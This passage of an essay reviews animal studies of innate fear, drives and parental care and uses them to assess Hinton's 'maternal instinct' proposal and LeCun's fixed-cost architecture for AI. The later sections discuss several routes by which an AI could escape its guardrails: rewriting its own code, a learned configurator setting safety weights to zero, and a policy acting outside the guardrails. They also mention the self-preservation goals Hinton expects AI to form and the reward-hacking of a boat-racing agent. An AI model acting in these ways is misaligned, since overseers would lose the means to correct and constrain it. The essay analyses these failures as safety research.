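Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories are often unafraid of snakes. Most become very afraid after a few sessions of watching a wild-reared monkey panic at one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) asked whether monkeys would learn to fear any object this way or only some.

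The researchers edited videotapes so that the same terrified monkey appeared to be reacting to a toy snake in one version and to silk flowers in the other. In the first experiment, 22 laboratory-reared monkeys watched one kind of tape or the other over 12 sessions. The researchers tested the monkeys' fear by seeing whether they would reach over the object to get food. Monkeys that watched the snake tapes became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower tapes did not become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys likewise learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

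In related work, Cook and Mineka used the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals for food. Monkeys learned about both at a similar rate, so the flowers were not too dull for them to learn about.

A rhesus monkey can therefore develop a fear of snakes without being born with it, but this requires a bias that makes the fear easy to learn and the company of monkeys that already have it. The crocodile result suggests that the bias covers more than snakes, though it is unclear which features the monkeys respond to.

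Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, proposed that evolution has given mammals a fear module centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. In their account, the module responds automatically and most readily to ancient dangers, and conscious thought has little control over it. The evidence from people is harder to interpret because volunteers have all heard about snakes before they reach the laboratory, and most experiments have measured small changes in sweating rather than strong fear. Some experiments have also failed to replicate the main effect.

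### Mice that stop running from a shadow

A mouse that sees a dark disc expanding overhead runs for shelter, as it would from a diving bird. The midbrain can produce this escape without the cortex. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, traced what happens in the brain when mice learn to ignore the disc.

Mice that can reach a shelter often keep fleeing from a dark disc for several sessions, which may stop them from learning that it is harmless. Researchers therefore blocked the way to the shelter and showed the mice discs of increasing contrast. After the researchers removed the barrier, the mice rarely fled, even from the darkest disc.

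The team then switched parts of the brain off or on at different times. The two areas that mattered most were a group of higher visual areas in the cortex and the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region of mostly inhibitory cells between the cortex and the midbrain.

| Intervention | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual areas off | Before learning | Mice fled as usual |
| Higher visual areas off | During learning | Mice did not learn and kept fleeing |
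| Higher visual areas off | After learning | Mice still ignored the disc |
| vLGN off | After learning | Mice fled again |
| vLGN cells with input from those visual areas on | Before learning | Mice fled much less |

Mice need their higher visual areas to learn, but not to use what they have learned. The lasting change is in the vLGN. Before learning, other inhibitory cells hold back the vLGN cells that receive signals from those visual areas. During learning, chemicals called endocannabinoids weaken this inhibition, so those vLGN cells respond more strongly to the disc and suppress the midbrain's escape circuit. When the researchers blocked endocannabinoid signalling in the vLGN during training, the mice did not learn.

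The escape reaction was still intact, since it returned as soon as the vLGN was turned off and disappeared again when the vLGN was turned back on. That result alone could be misleading, because the vLGN also restrains escape in untrained mice. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior by the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus*, suppressing its inhibitory cells raised the chance that mice would flee from a faint disc from 37% to 82%. Mederos and colleagues have a stronger case because they also found that destroying only the vLGN cells with input from the higher visual areas impaired learning, while destroying a larger group with input from the primary visual cortex did not.

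In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses to a visual looming stimulus*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) used a different procedure and found a more complicated result. They showed mice harmless discs on six days, until the mice no longer froze or sheltered. The change lasted at least three weeks and carried over to a new arena. The midbrain areas that normally drive escape also responded less to the disc. Those areas may have changed themselves, or they may have been under stronger inhibition of the kind that Mederos and colleagues describe.

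The researchers then paired the disc once with a shock to the feet. The next day the mice froze at the disc again, but the midbrain responses largely stayed low. Switching off certain cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, now prevented freezing. These cells had also been active when the mice first saw a disc, but switching them off at that stage had not affected the mice's fear.

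The mice were showing much the same behaviour as before but with a different cause, though to an observer it would look as if the old instinct had returned. The earlier fear still seemed to matter, because the same treatment did not teach the mice to fear a disc that darkened without growing, which had never frightened them.

### Liking what hurts

Learning can replace an inborn reaction, not just suppress it. In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory in St Petersburg, Maria Erofeeva gave dogs food after an electric shock to the skin, beginning with a weak current and gradually raising it. Eventually, a current that would normally have made a dog struggle made it salivate and turn towards the place where food arrived. In his lectures, published in English in 1927, Pavlov said that such dogs showed no defensive reaction at all.

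The reversal failed when the current was applied to skin directly over bone, which Pavlov attributed to a stronger defensive reaction there. When Erofeeva moved the shock to one new patch of skin after another, the training held for a while and then collapsed. The dog struggled violently, even when the shock returned to the original place. Like the mouse's escape, the defensive reaction had persisted while the animal wasn't showing it.

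Shock was useful to these dogs because it signaled food, but many people come to like a painful sensation for itself. Young children reject chili, which contains capsaicin, a chemical that activates the nerve endings that detect burning heat. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleague Deborah Schiller studied how people acquire the taste, partly in a Mexican village where nearly everyone ate chili daily. Children there began to like it at around five to eight years old, after seeing older people enjoy it and adding a little to their own food.

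Rozin and Schiller found that people who regularly eat chilies are only slightly less sensitive to the burn, so numbness does not explain why they come to like it. Many like it best just below the point where it becomes unbearable. Rozin suggested that part of the pleasure comes from knowing that the body's alarm is false. The inborn circuit for pain still seems to work, because rubbing an eye after chopping chilies still hurts.

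In experiments published in 1979, Rozin and his colleagues tried to produce the same liking in rats. They gave rats chili in their food for long periods, introduced it gradually, and paired it with recovery from a vitamin deficiency. Some treatments weakened the aversion, but none produced anything like the strong preference common in people. The village's dogs and pigs, which ate spicy leftovers, did not generally prefer spicy food either.

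Repeated exposure and good consequences are therefore not enough to reverse the aversion to peppery food, at least in rats, but company may help. In 1989 the psychologist Bennett Galef reported that rats became more willing to eat peppery food after spending time with another rat that had just eaten it. Rozin also found that two captive chimpanzees that lived closely with people liked spicy crackers. Two chimpanzees are too few to show how common this is, but they make it unlikely that only humans can reverse the aversion.

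### Experience inside the hypothalamus

In most of these cases, learning worked around an inborn circuit or gave it new triggers. In 2017 Ryan Remedios, David Anderson and colleagues found that experience also affects activity in the hypothalamus, the region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, mating, aggression and parental care. They placed tiny microscopes in the brains of male mice and recorded from a group of cells that control both mating and fighting.

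In male mice with social and sexual experience, females activated one set of these cells and other males activated a noticeably different set. In inexperienced adult males, the two sets largely overlapped, and they separated gradually as the mice gained experience. The sets did not separate in males that could sniff other mice but not mount or attack them. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate them by the next day, when the males also began to attack other males.

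So cells that biologists had regarded as hardwired for sex and aggression respond differently after experience. The recordings do not show where the change happened. Connections within the hypothalamus may have changed, or the cells may have been receiving more distinct signals from elsewhere.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, acknowledge that the steering subsystem, their term for the regions that supply inborn drives, changes during life. Puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of competing drives. Chen and Macosko compare these changes to updating the variables in a program, and contrast them with the gradual learning of the cortex. The mouse result is hard to classify as either. The separation was gradual and needed a particular kind of experience, as learning does, but half an hour of mating might also have triggered a change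 that the brain was already prepared to make. Lehrman had raised the same difficulty for Lorenz's distinction between two kinds of experience.

### The cases compared

The table compares these cases on each of the four senses of "fixed". The wiring column covers inborn circuits for reward and for reactions such as fleeing.

| Case | Wiring | Triggers | Learned values | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
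| Pigs carrying coins | No sign of change | Coins came to trigger rooting | Coins probably came to signal food | Rooting replaced carrying |
| Sodium-deprived rats | Probably the same rule | Strong salt became pleasant | Salt cue became attractive without retasting | Avoidance became approach |
| Rats ill after saccharin | No sign of change | Sweetness came to trigger disgust | Sweet water became bad | Rats drank less of it |
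| Monkeys watching frightened monkeys | Not measured | Snakes came to trigger fear, flowers did not | Not measured separately | Monkeys avoided snakes |
| Mice seeing harmless discs | Escape circuit intact, but more inhibited | Disc no longer triggered escape | Not measured separately | Mice stopped fleeing |
| Dogs fed after shock | Defensive reaction could return | Shock came to trigger salivation | Shock came to signal food | Dogs turned towards food |
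| People who like chili | Burn still felt | Burn no longer triggered rejection | Burn became enjoyable | People sought it out |
| Male mice after mating | Cell responses changed, cause unclear | The two sexes activated more distinct sets of cells | Not measured | Males began to attack males |

Triggers changed in every row of the table, but the evidence that the wiring stayed the same is mostly indirect. Only the mouse studies recorded from or switched off the relevant circuits before and after learning. In the older experiments, what was happening inside the animal was inferred from its behavior.

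The evidence also comes from few species. Rats and mice supply most of the controlled experiments, and the salt and escape studies used small groups. The snake results come from laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys, and the shock-reversal results come from dogs in one laboratory. Domjan counts about three thousand reports of taste aversion, but fewer than a dozen that examined the well-known contrast between taste and shock by testing each kind of cue with each kind of punishment.

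## Parental care, and the proposal to give AI maternal instincts

In August 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. Biologists have studied parental care in several species, and their experiments show how much of it is present before a parent meets its young.

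### Hinton's proposal

Hinton told an industry conference in Las Vegas that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He thought that technology companies planned to stay in charge by keeping machines submissive, and that this would fail once the machines were much cleverer than people. Fortune (2025) reported that he expects any smart AI agent to develop two goals of its own, staying alive and getting more control. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* adds that Hinton did not know how developers could technically give AI maternal instincts, but thought it critical that researchers work on it.

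Hinton went into more detail that December. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) quotes him on what evolution has built into a mother. She finds her baby's crying unbearable, hormones act on her, she gets "lots of rewards" for treating the baby kindly, and she really cares about it. In his proposal, an AI with similar instincts would care about people unconditionally, and more than it cared about itself. If one went rogue, others like it would have to restrain it.

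A very capable machine might be able to rewrite its own code to remove the instinct. Hinton argued in the same interview that "it won't want to because it cares about us". He said most mothers would refuse an offer to turn off their maternal instincts because they know their child would suffer.

In October 2026 Hinton returned to the subject at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. The Spanish news agency EFE covered his talk in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, EFE reported that he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last even in a system able to modify its own code. He thinks there may be little time to find out. *KI als Mutter* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he considers it more than likely that AI will far outdo people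 at almost every intellectual task within a decade. *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026) reports that he believes almost nobody is working on how to make it care. A month before the talk, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

Some researchers disagreed with Hinton from the start. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told the Las Vegas conference that this was the wrong framing, because people should never give up their dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he called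 the idea a simplified version of his own plan to hardwire objectives into AI systems. He added that a useful side effect of parental instincts is that people and many animals also protect helpless or cute creatures of other species.

### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the biology that underlies care. According to TechCentral.ie's summary of his critique, maternal instincts in people depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. The same article suggests that people use the mother metaphor because they have no satisfying engineering way to control AI.

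Thagard is right that software has no oxytocin, the hormone most often linked with maternal bonding. But Hinton's plan needs a machine that reliably protects people, and a machine may be able to do that without oxytocin. Animals come to care for young in different ways. A male songbird feeds his chicks without having been pregnant, and some rats care for pups after surgeons have removed the glands that make pregnancy hormones. Whether a machine could feel anything for people is a separate question. Hinton wants it to care genuinely, but a machine that protected people without feelings would still keep them safe.

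Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes writers who agree with Thagard but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry, partly because a simulated emotion is "strategic". If they mean that the display of care serves some other end, this is a more serious objection for safety. A system that learned to sound caring because people rewarded it might stop once the rewards stopped. But the remedy would be to change what the system is trained to pursue, and the same worry applies to people, who can fake affection even though they have the right chemistry.

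### Hormones and contact in rats

In 1967 Jay Rosenblatt, a colleague of Lehrman's, published an experiment on whether rats need the hormones of pregnancy to become maternal. Virgin female rats usually avoid pups at first, and some kill them. He kept virgins with young pups and replaced the pups every day, because virgins have no milk to feed them. Within about a week, most of the virgins were carrying the pups to a nest, licking them and crouching over them as mothers do. Females without ovaries or a pituitary gland took about as long, and so did males.

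A rat that has just given birth does all this almost at once. Joseph Terkel and Rosenblatt tested whether something in her blood causes this. They connected new mothers to virgins with tubing that exchanged their blood while both rats moved freely. The virgins began to care for pups after about 15 hours, instead of several days.

Hormones greatly reduce how much contact a rat needs before she starts caring for pups. They seem to do this partly by overcoming an aversion to pups. Alison Fleming and Rosenblatt found that virgin rats began caring for pups much sooner if they had lost their sense of smell, which suggests that the odour of pups keeps inexperienced rats away.

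Pups are also a powerful reward for a mother. In 1969 W. E. Wilsoncroft let mother rats press a bar to obtain pups, and one collected 684 in three hours. This attraction weakens as the pups get older. Brandi Mattson, Joan Morrell and colleagues let mothers choose between a chamber where they had been with pups and one where they had received cocaine. Eight days after giving birth the mothers tended to choose the pup chamber, but by day 16 they preferred the cocaine chamber. The reward Hinton mentions therefore has a built-in time limit, which probably suits both mother and young, since rat pups are close to weaning by day 16.

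### How a ewe comes to accept one lamb

Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* contrasts a mother rat, which will retrieve almost any pup, with a ewe, which becomes attracted to one particular lamb. Damage to certain core brain regions makes mothers of both species lose interest in their young, which indicates that the two share much of the underlying brain circuitry.

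In sheep, giving birth prompts the mother to care for her lamb. As the lamb passes through the birth canal, the stretching causes the ewe's brain to release oxytocin. In 1983 Barry Keverne and colleagues imitated the stretching by hand in ewes that were not pregnant but had received hormones. After a few minutes, ewes that would otherwise have ignored or butted a lamb began to lick it and let it suckle.

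Over the next few hours the ewe learns the smell of her own lamb, and then butts away any other that tries to suckle. If a farmer takes the lamb away at birth and brings it back 12 hours later, most ewes reject it. This resembles imprinting with the roles reversed, since the parent has a short time to learn to recognize its young. As with the chick, researchers can sometimes reopen this period. Keverne's team found that repeating the stimulation could make a ewe accept a strange lamb after she had bonded with her own.

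Ewes that cannot smell still mother lambs, but they accept other ewes' lambs as well as their own. The readiness to care is therefore separate from how a ewe chooses which lamb to care for. Two ewes that can smell may have nearly identical brains and hormones, yet each will drive off the other's lamb. An AI with this kind of instinct might be devoted to the first people it came to know and indifferent or hostile to everyone else.

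### Mice that kill pups and mice that rescue them

Most virgin male laboratory mice attack pups, while fathers usually look after them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues traced much of this care to cells in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus that contain the signalling molecule galanin. Destroying many of these cells sharply reduced parental care in both sexes. When the researchers used light to switch the cells on in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them.

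Johannes Kohl and others in Dulac's group later found that these cells control several parts of care through separate connections. One set promoted grooming, another made mice work harder to cross a barrier to reach pups, and a third reduced their interest in other adults. In 2021, Anita Autry and colleagues described a different group of cells that promotes attacks on pups. Silencing these cells made virgin males less likely to attack, and activating them in females led to neglect or aggression.

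A virgin male that kills pups already has a circuit for looking after them, so an animal can have the wiring for an objective without showing that objective in its behavior.

Mating normally changes a male mouse's behaviour, but only after a delay. Frederick vom Saal found that male mice stop killing pups about three weeks after mating, when the female would be giving birth. They start again about two months after mating, when any pups they fathered would have left the nest. Glenn Perrigo, vom Saal and a colleague then kept mated males under artificial days of 22 or 27 hours. The males changed after a certain number of these days, regardless of how much real time had passed. Male mice thus use the number of days since mating as a proxy for whether nearby pups are likely to be theirs, and in these experiments they spared pups that weren't.

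Hinton's first example of what evolution built in was that a mother can't bear the sound of crying. In mice, at least part of this response is learned. A pup that has fallen out of the nest makes ultrasonic calls, and its mother carries it back, but many virgin females ignore the same calls. In 2015 Bianca Marlin, Robert Froemke and colleagues housed virgins with a mother and her litter. Virgins that also received oxytocin began retrieving pups sooner. Pairing the calls with oxytocin made neurons in the auditory cortex respond to them more reliably. Once a mouse had learned to retrieve, blocking oxytocin there made little difference, so the hormone helps her learn what the calls mean but isn't needed for her to use that knowledge.

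Virgins also learn from other mice. Ioana Carcea, Froemke and colleagues (2021) filmed virgins living with mothers and saw the mothers chase the virgins towards the nest. Some virgins learned to retrieve pups just by watching a mother through a transparent barrier, but an opaque barrier prevented this.

Human mothers also need time and information. In an article from the Genetic Literacy Project (2022), the psychologist Helena Rutherford explains that hormones prime a mother for caretaking, while cues from the baby help her work out what it needs. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy adds that becoming a mother is "a process" rather than "a switch".

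### Mothers that neglect or attack their young

In the 1960s Harry Harlow's laboratory in Wisconsin bred female rhesus monkeys that had grown up without mothers. Many ignored their first infants, and some attacked or killed them. The hormones of pregnancy and birth were therefore not enough to ensure care. Many took better care of a second infant, and females that had grown up with other young monkeys tended to be better mothers than those raised alone.

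Isolation damages a monkey's social behaviour in general, so Harlow's results do not show that monkeys learn mothering from their own mothers. Dario Maestripieri came closer to testing this in a 2005 study that swapped newborn females between abusive and non-abusive mothers. Of the 16 females raised by abusive mothers, nine abused their own first infants, and those nine included both biological and foster daughters. None of the females raised by non-abusive mothers did so, even when their biological mothers were abusive. The groups were small, but the design separates the effects of upbringing from those of inheritance, which Harlow's could not.

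Killing young can also be part of an ordinary mother's behaviour. Golden hamsters often eat some of their newborn pups. In 1977 Corinne Day and Bennett Galef found that mothers ate more pups when the experimenters added pups to the litter and fewer when they took pups away. The mothers seemed to be adjusting the litter to a size they could raise while still caring for the remaining pups. *Love, lust, and physical intimacy* (2025) proposes that attachment to offspring began as a loss of appetite after spawning, which kept parents from eating their young.

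### Birds that feed cuckoos

A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has thrown the warbler's own eggs out of the nest and grown several times larger than the warbler. The warbler's parental care works normally but goes to the wrong bird.

Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed in the 1990s how a single cuckoo chick gets as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring based on the area of open mouths they see and the amount of begging they hear. A cuckoo has only one mouth, but it calls so fast that it sounds like many chicks. When the researchers put a blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in the nest, the warblers gave it less food than they gave a cuckoo. They gave it the same amount as a cuckoo when a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls.

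Many of the warblers learn to recognise their own eggs and throw out a cuckoo's, but they do not learn what their own chicks look like. In 1993 the biologist Arnon Lotem suggested that learning would be too risky. If a bird learned the appearance of its chicks from its first brood, and that brood happened to be a cuckoo, it would accept cuckoos and reject its real chicks in every later year. A bird that accepts any chick in the nest loses only the broods in which a cuckoo has laid. Eggs are safer to learn because the bird usually sees its own eggs even if a cuckoo has added one.

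Some other host species have evolved better defences. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of nests that contained only a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, though they still raised the cuckoo more often than not.

LeCun is right that parental instincts can extend to other species, but the cuckoo shows that this can be a weakness. If an AI protected whatever gave the right signals of need, anyone who learned to produce those signals could direct its help. It might also come to favour an artificial source of the signals over people, as the warblers favour a loud chick.

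### How far a baby controls its mother

A baby's cries influence its mother because responding to them has usually helped her to leave descendants. The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1974 that the interests of mother and young should diverge at some point. Suppose that another feed raises one chick's prospects by B but lowers those of its future full siblings by C, both measured in expected surviving offspring. The mother is equally related to all her young, so selection favours her giving the feed as long as B > C. The chick shares all its genes with itself but, on average, only half with a full sibling. Selection therefore favours its demanding food as long as

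B > C/2

If C is 10 and B is 15, both do best if the mother feeds the chick. As the chick grows and needs her less, B might fall to 7, and then the chick should still beg but the mother should refuse. If B falls below 5, even the chick does better if the food goes to its siblings. Weaning conflicts occur when B is between 5 and 10, and in that range a baby that really controlled its mother would reduce her reproduction.

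A baby's influence is also narrow. It can make its mother come and feed it, but she decides where they live and what is good for it. An adult in an AI's care might want much more control than that, which is close to Li's objection.

Hinton could reply that designers can improve on evolution. An AI need not have other offspring to provide for or its own reproduction to protect, so its care for people could continue when a mother's would stop. This is reasonable, but it weakens his argument from precedent, because the more an AI's care differs from that of real mothers, the less their success shows that it would work.

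### What a designer would have to supply

In animals, the circuits that drive care are largely inborn, and so are the crude cues that first attract a parent. Learning often determines who receives the care and how skilfully the parent provides it. A designer copying this arrangement would have to solve several separate problems.

| Part of care | How animals manage it | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|
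| Recognising who needs care | Cues such as calls and smells, which a cuckoo can imitate | A way of identifying people that covers everyone and is hard to fake |
| Becoming willing to care | Birth, mating or days of contact | Care from the start, before it has much power |
| Staying willing | Rewards that last about as long as the young need them | Rewards that do not fade |
| Knowing how to help | Practice, feedback from the young and the example of other parents | Training on what people need, including when to leave them alone |
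| Limiting care | Weaning, and rejection of strangers or surplus young | Limits that people choose |

Nobody yet knows how to meet the first requirement in full, because "person" is a much more abstract category than "calling pup". The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, since an AI with no limits on its care could become overprotective, and one with a mother's limits might abandon people.

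Hinton argues that a caring machine would not choose to stop caring. That would protect its care only against deliberate removal, and the animal evidence shows that care can end in other ways. A ewe stops caring for her newborn lamb after 12 hours apart, and a rat finds pups less rewarding on day 16, because the conditions that sustained their care have changed. An AI might likewise lose a protective disposition through further training or in an unfamiliar situation, without ever deciding to remove it. These experiments offer no evidence about whether an AI would edit its own code, since rats and ewes cannot make comparable changes to their own brains.

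## A fixed cost module with a critic that learns

LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, which he had published in far more detail three years earlier. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine whose basic objectives sit in a module that training never changes. Nearly everything else in the machine learns, including a second module that uses experience to predict the first module's future output. The paper is a position paper, and LeCun expected the obstacles to take many years to work out.

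### How the machine chooses what to do

A perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world. A world model predicts the state that will follow a given action. The cost module gives each state a number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort, with high energy for pain and low energy for pleasure. An actor module searches for actions that keep energy low.

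Suppose that a household robot has to carry a pan of soup to the table. It would plan as follows:

1. Perception estimates the present state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, using s[t + 1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the robot adds up the scores: F = Σ C(s[t]), for t from 1 to T.
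5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower F, and the robot repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds no cheaper sequence.
6. The robot carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it for decades. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model, mostly by watching, so it can predict that a fast turn will spill the soup. He still describes intelligence in these terms. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains planning as specifying a desired state and searching for actions that lead to it.

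Planning is slow, so the robot also has a faster mode. After planning a task many times, it trains a policy to produce similar actions directly from what it perceives. In this mode, it chooses actions without using the world model or the cost module.

### Fixed terms with adjustable weights

The cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s)

TC(s) = Σ v_j TC_j(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, each IC_i is a separate drive, and u_i is that drive's weight. LeCun's examples for a robot include physical damage, dangerous heat and a low battery, along with social drives such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour.

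TC is the trainable critic, with its own terms and weights. The robot's memory stores past states along with the intrinsic costs that followed them. In the simplest case, the critic learns by reducing the squared error

(IC(s_τ+δ) − TC(s_τ))²

where s_τ is a past state and s_τ+δ is the state a little later. A robot that has burned itself on a stove will therefore come to score a glowing ring as costly before it touches one. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, compare changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people.

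The intrinsic cost is a reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic holds learned values. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", because otherwise the machine might drift towards bad behaviour.

However, the weights u_i and v_j do not have this protection. A separate module, the configurator, sets them so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. LeCun expects the configurator to learn how to break a task into subgoals, but he leaves open how it could do so and calls it the most mysterious part of the proposal.

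In a made-up example, a child is standing between the robot and the table, and the robot can either squeeze past with the hot soup or wait. IC_1 is the risk to people, IC_2 is the delay, and the weight on delay stays at 1.

| Plan | Risk (IC_1) | Delay (IC_2) | Cost if u_1 = 10 | Cost if u_1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The robot waits when risk has a weight of 10 and squeezes past when the weight is 2. The same function measures risk in both cases, so an engineer who inspected only that function would find nothing wrong. At a weight of zero, the drive would still exist in the machine but have no effect.

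So LeCun makes only the individual drives immutable. The total that the machine minimises can change whenever the configurator changes the weights, and the configurator learns. This could get worse if engineers trained the configurator to lower the same cost that it weights. The easiest solution would then be to set every weight u_i to zero, which makes the intrinsic cost zero whatever happens to the soup or the child.

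LeCun writes that a simple reweighting may suit the intrinsic cost, whereas anything more complex could make the basic drives hard to control, including those that serve as safety guardrails. But as the example shows, even a simple reweighting can switch a guardrail off. Designers could fix the weights on safety terms, or at least set a minimum for them, and let the configurator adjust only the rest. The machine would then be less flexible, and the designers would have to decide in advance how much risk justifies how much delay.

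Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a newer architecture with a controller, System M, that switches between learning by watching and learning by acting. They would train the controller in an outer loop modelled on evolution, which would also set the starting state of the systems that learn. A configurator might learn this way, and a search process would then produce the controller's settings, instead of an engineer who could explain each one. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that learning by acting depends on well-specified reward functions, which are rarely available in natural environments.

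### Guardrails as instincts

LeCun has compared built-in objectives to animal drives for years. Slides from his Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024) list being driven by objectives among the traits that people and animals share. In a 2025 response to Hinton, he proposed machines that could act only to achieve goals set by people, and only within guardrails. He called these objectives and guardrails the AI equivalent of instincts or drives (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*).

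The two guardrails he considers most important are submission to people and empathy. He would add many simpler ones, such as the example reported by The Decoder that a robot must not swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. Futurism quotes him, in *Yann Thoughts*, as predicting that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

This use of "instinct" is closer to Lorenz's view of 1965 than to his view of the 1930s, since the fixed part is the standard for judging results. LeCun would rather give a machine an objective than program its movements, because a programmed behaviour fails when conditions change, while a machine with an objective can find another way to reach it.

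LeCun's comparison of guardrails to instincts supports less than he wants it to, because animals often act against their instincts. A mouse that has learned to ignore an overhead shadow still has a working escape circuit, and people who enjoy chili still feel the burn. If guardrails worked the same way, learning could suppress their effect while leaving them intact.

LeCun's equations allow this in two ways. First, a guardrail that is one term in a sum can be outweighed by the other terms, as in the soup example. A true constraint would remove dangerous plans before the machine compared the rest. LeCun's 2025 wording suggests such a constraint, but his 2022 equations don't include one. Second, when the machine acts from its trained policy without planning, the cost module cannot reject an action. The policy imitates plans that respected the guardrails in the situations the machine practised,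 but nothing in the design guarantees that it will respect them in a new one. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports LeCun's view that built-in guardrails will make future AI safe by construction. At best, this holds in the slow mode, and only if the world model predicts the danger.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that leads to an urge to dominate. That is a good reason not to expect such an instinct to appear by itself. But LeCun's 2022 design gives robots hunger and pain, and a robot that minimises both has some reason to keep itself charged and undamaged.

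### Learning and steering in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain in a similar way. His learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. He thinks it starts life knowing almost nothing useful and learns within a lifetime. His steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies inborn reactions and drives, and its signals train the learning subsystem. In LeCun's terms, the steering subsystem contains the intrinsic cost, and the learning subsystem contains the critic, the world model and the policy.

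Chen and Macosko, who credit Byrnes with the idea, support it with recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort millions of cells by the genes they use. The greatest variety of neuron types is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex handles the most complex tasks. The cortex, cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus contain far more neurons but repeat much the same types.

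Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what each subsystem has to do. A general learning method can handle faces, music or language with the same components because the content comes from experience. A larger brain therefore mostly needs more copies of those components. Inborn functions need specialised parts. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in order, with adjustments for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. They compare such circuits to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where a programmer has to write out every special case.

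The atlases are good evidence that genes specify the deep regions in more detail. They are weaker evidence that these regions stay fixed, because counting cell types doesn't show whether experience changes the circuits built from them. The cells for mating and fighting in the mouse hypothalamus did respond differently after social experience. Also, not all these cell types belong to a reward function. A circuit that controls swallowing produces a movement and need not score anything as good or bad. The better evidence for inborn scoring comes from experiments that Chen and Macosko cite, in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea.

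LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala. The comparison is odd because the intrinsic cost module never learns, while much of the learning in conditioned fear takes place in the amygdala.

Which part of the system adjusts the weights matters more. Animals also have roughly fixed terms with adjustable weights, since changes such as puberty shift the balance between their drives. Chen and Macosko assign these adjustments to the steering subsystem, which makes them in response to triggers that evolution selected. LeCun assigns them to the configurator, which he compares to the prefrontal cortex, part of the learning subsystem. A person can decide to skip lunch but can't set hunger to zero by thinking. A machine with LeCun's configurator might be able to set the equivalent term to zero.

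Chen and Macosko also point out that a drive can become harmful by staying the same while the world changes. Caribou time their migration by day length, but temperature determines when the plants they eat grow. As the climate has warmed, the plants' growing season has shifted, but the caribou still leave at the same time of year. Human beings inherited a liking for food rich in calories, which served them well until shops filled with refined sugar. Chen and Macosko see the same failure in an AI trained to play a boat-racing game, which earned more points by circling to collect power-ups than by finishing the race.

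This evidence counts against making a cost permanently unchangeable. LeCun's ban on outside modification would protect a good objective from tampering, but it would also stop engineers from correcting an objective that no longer suited the world. Evolution takes many generations to correct outdated drives, and engineers would presumably want to act sooner.

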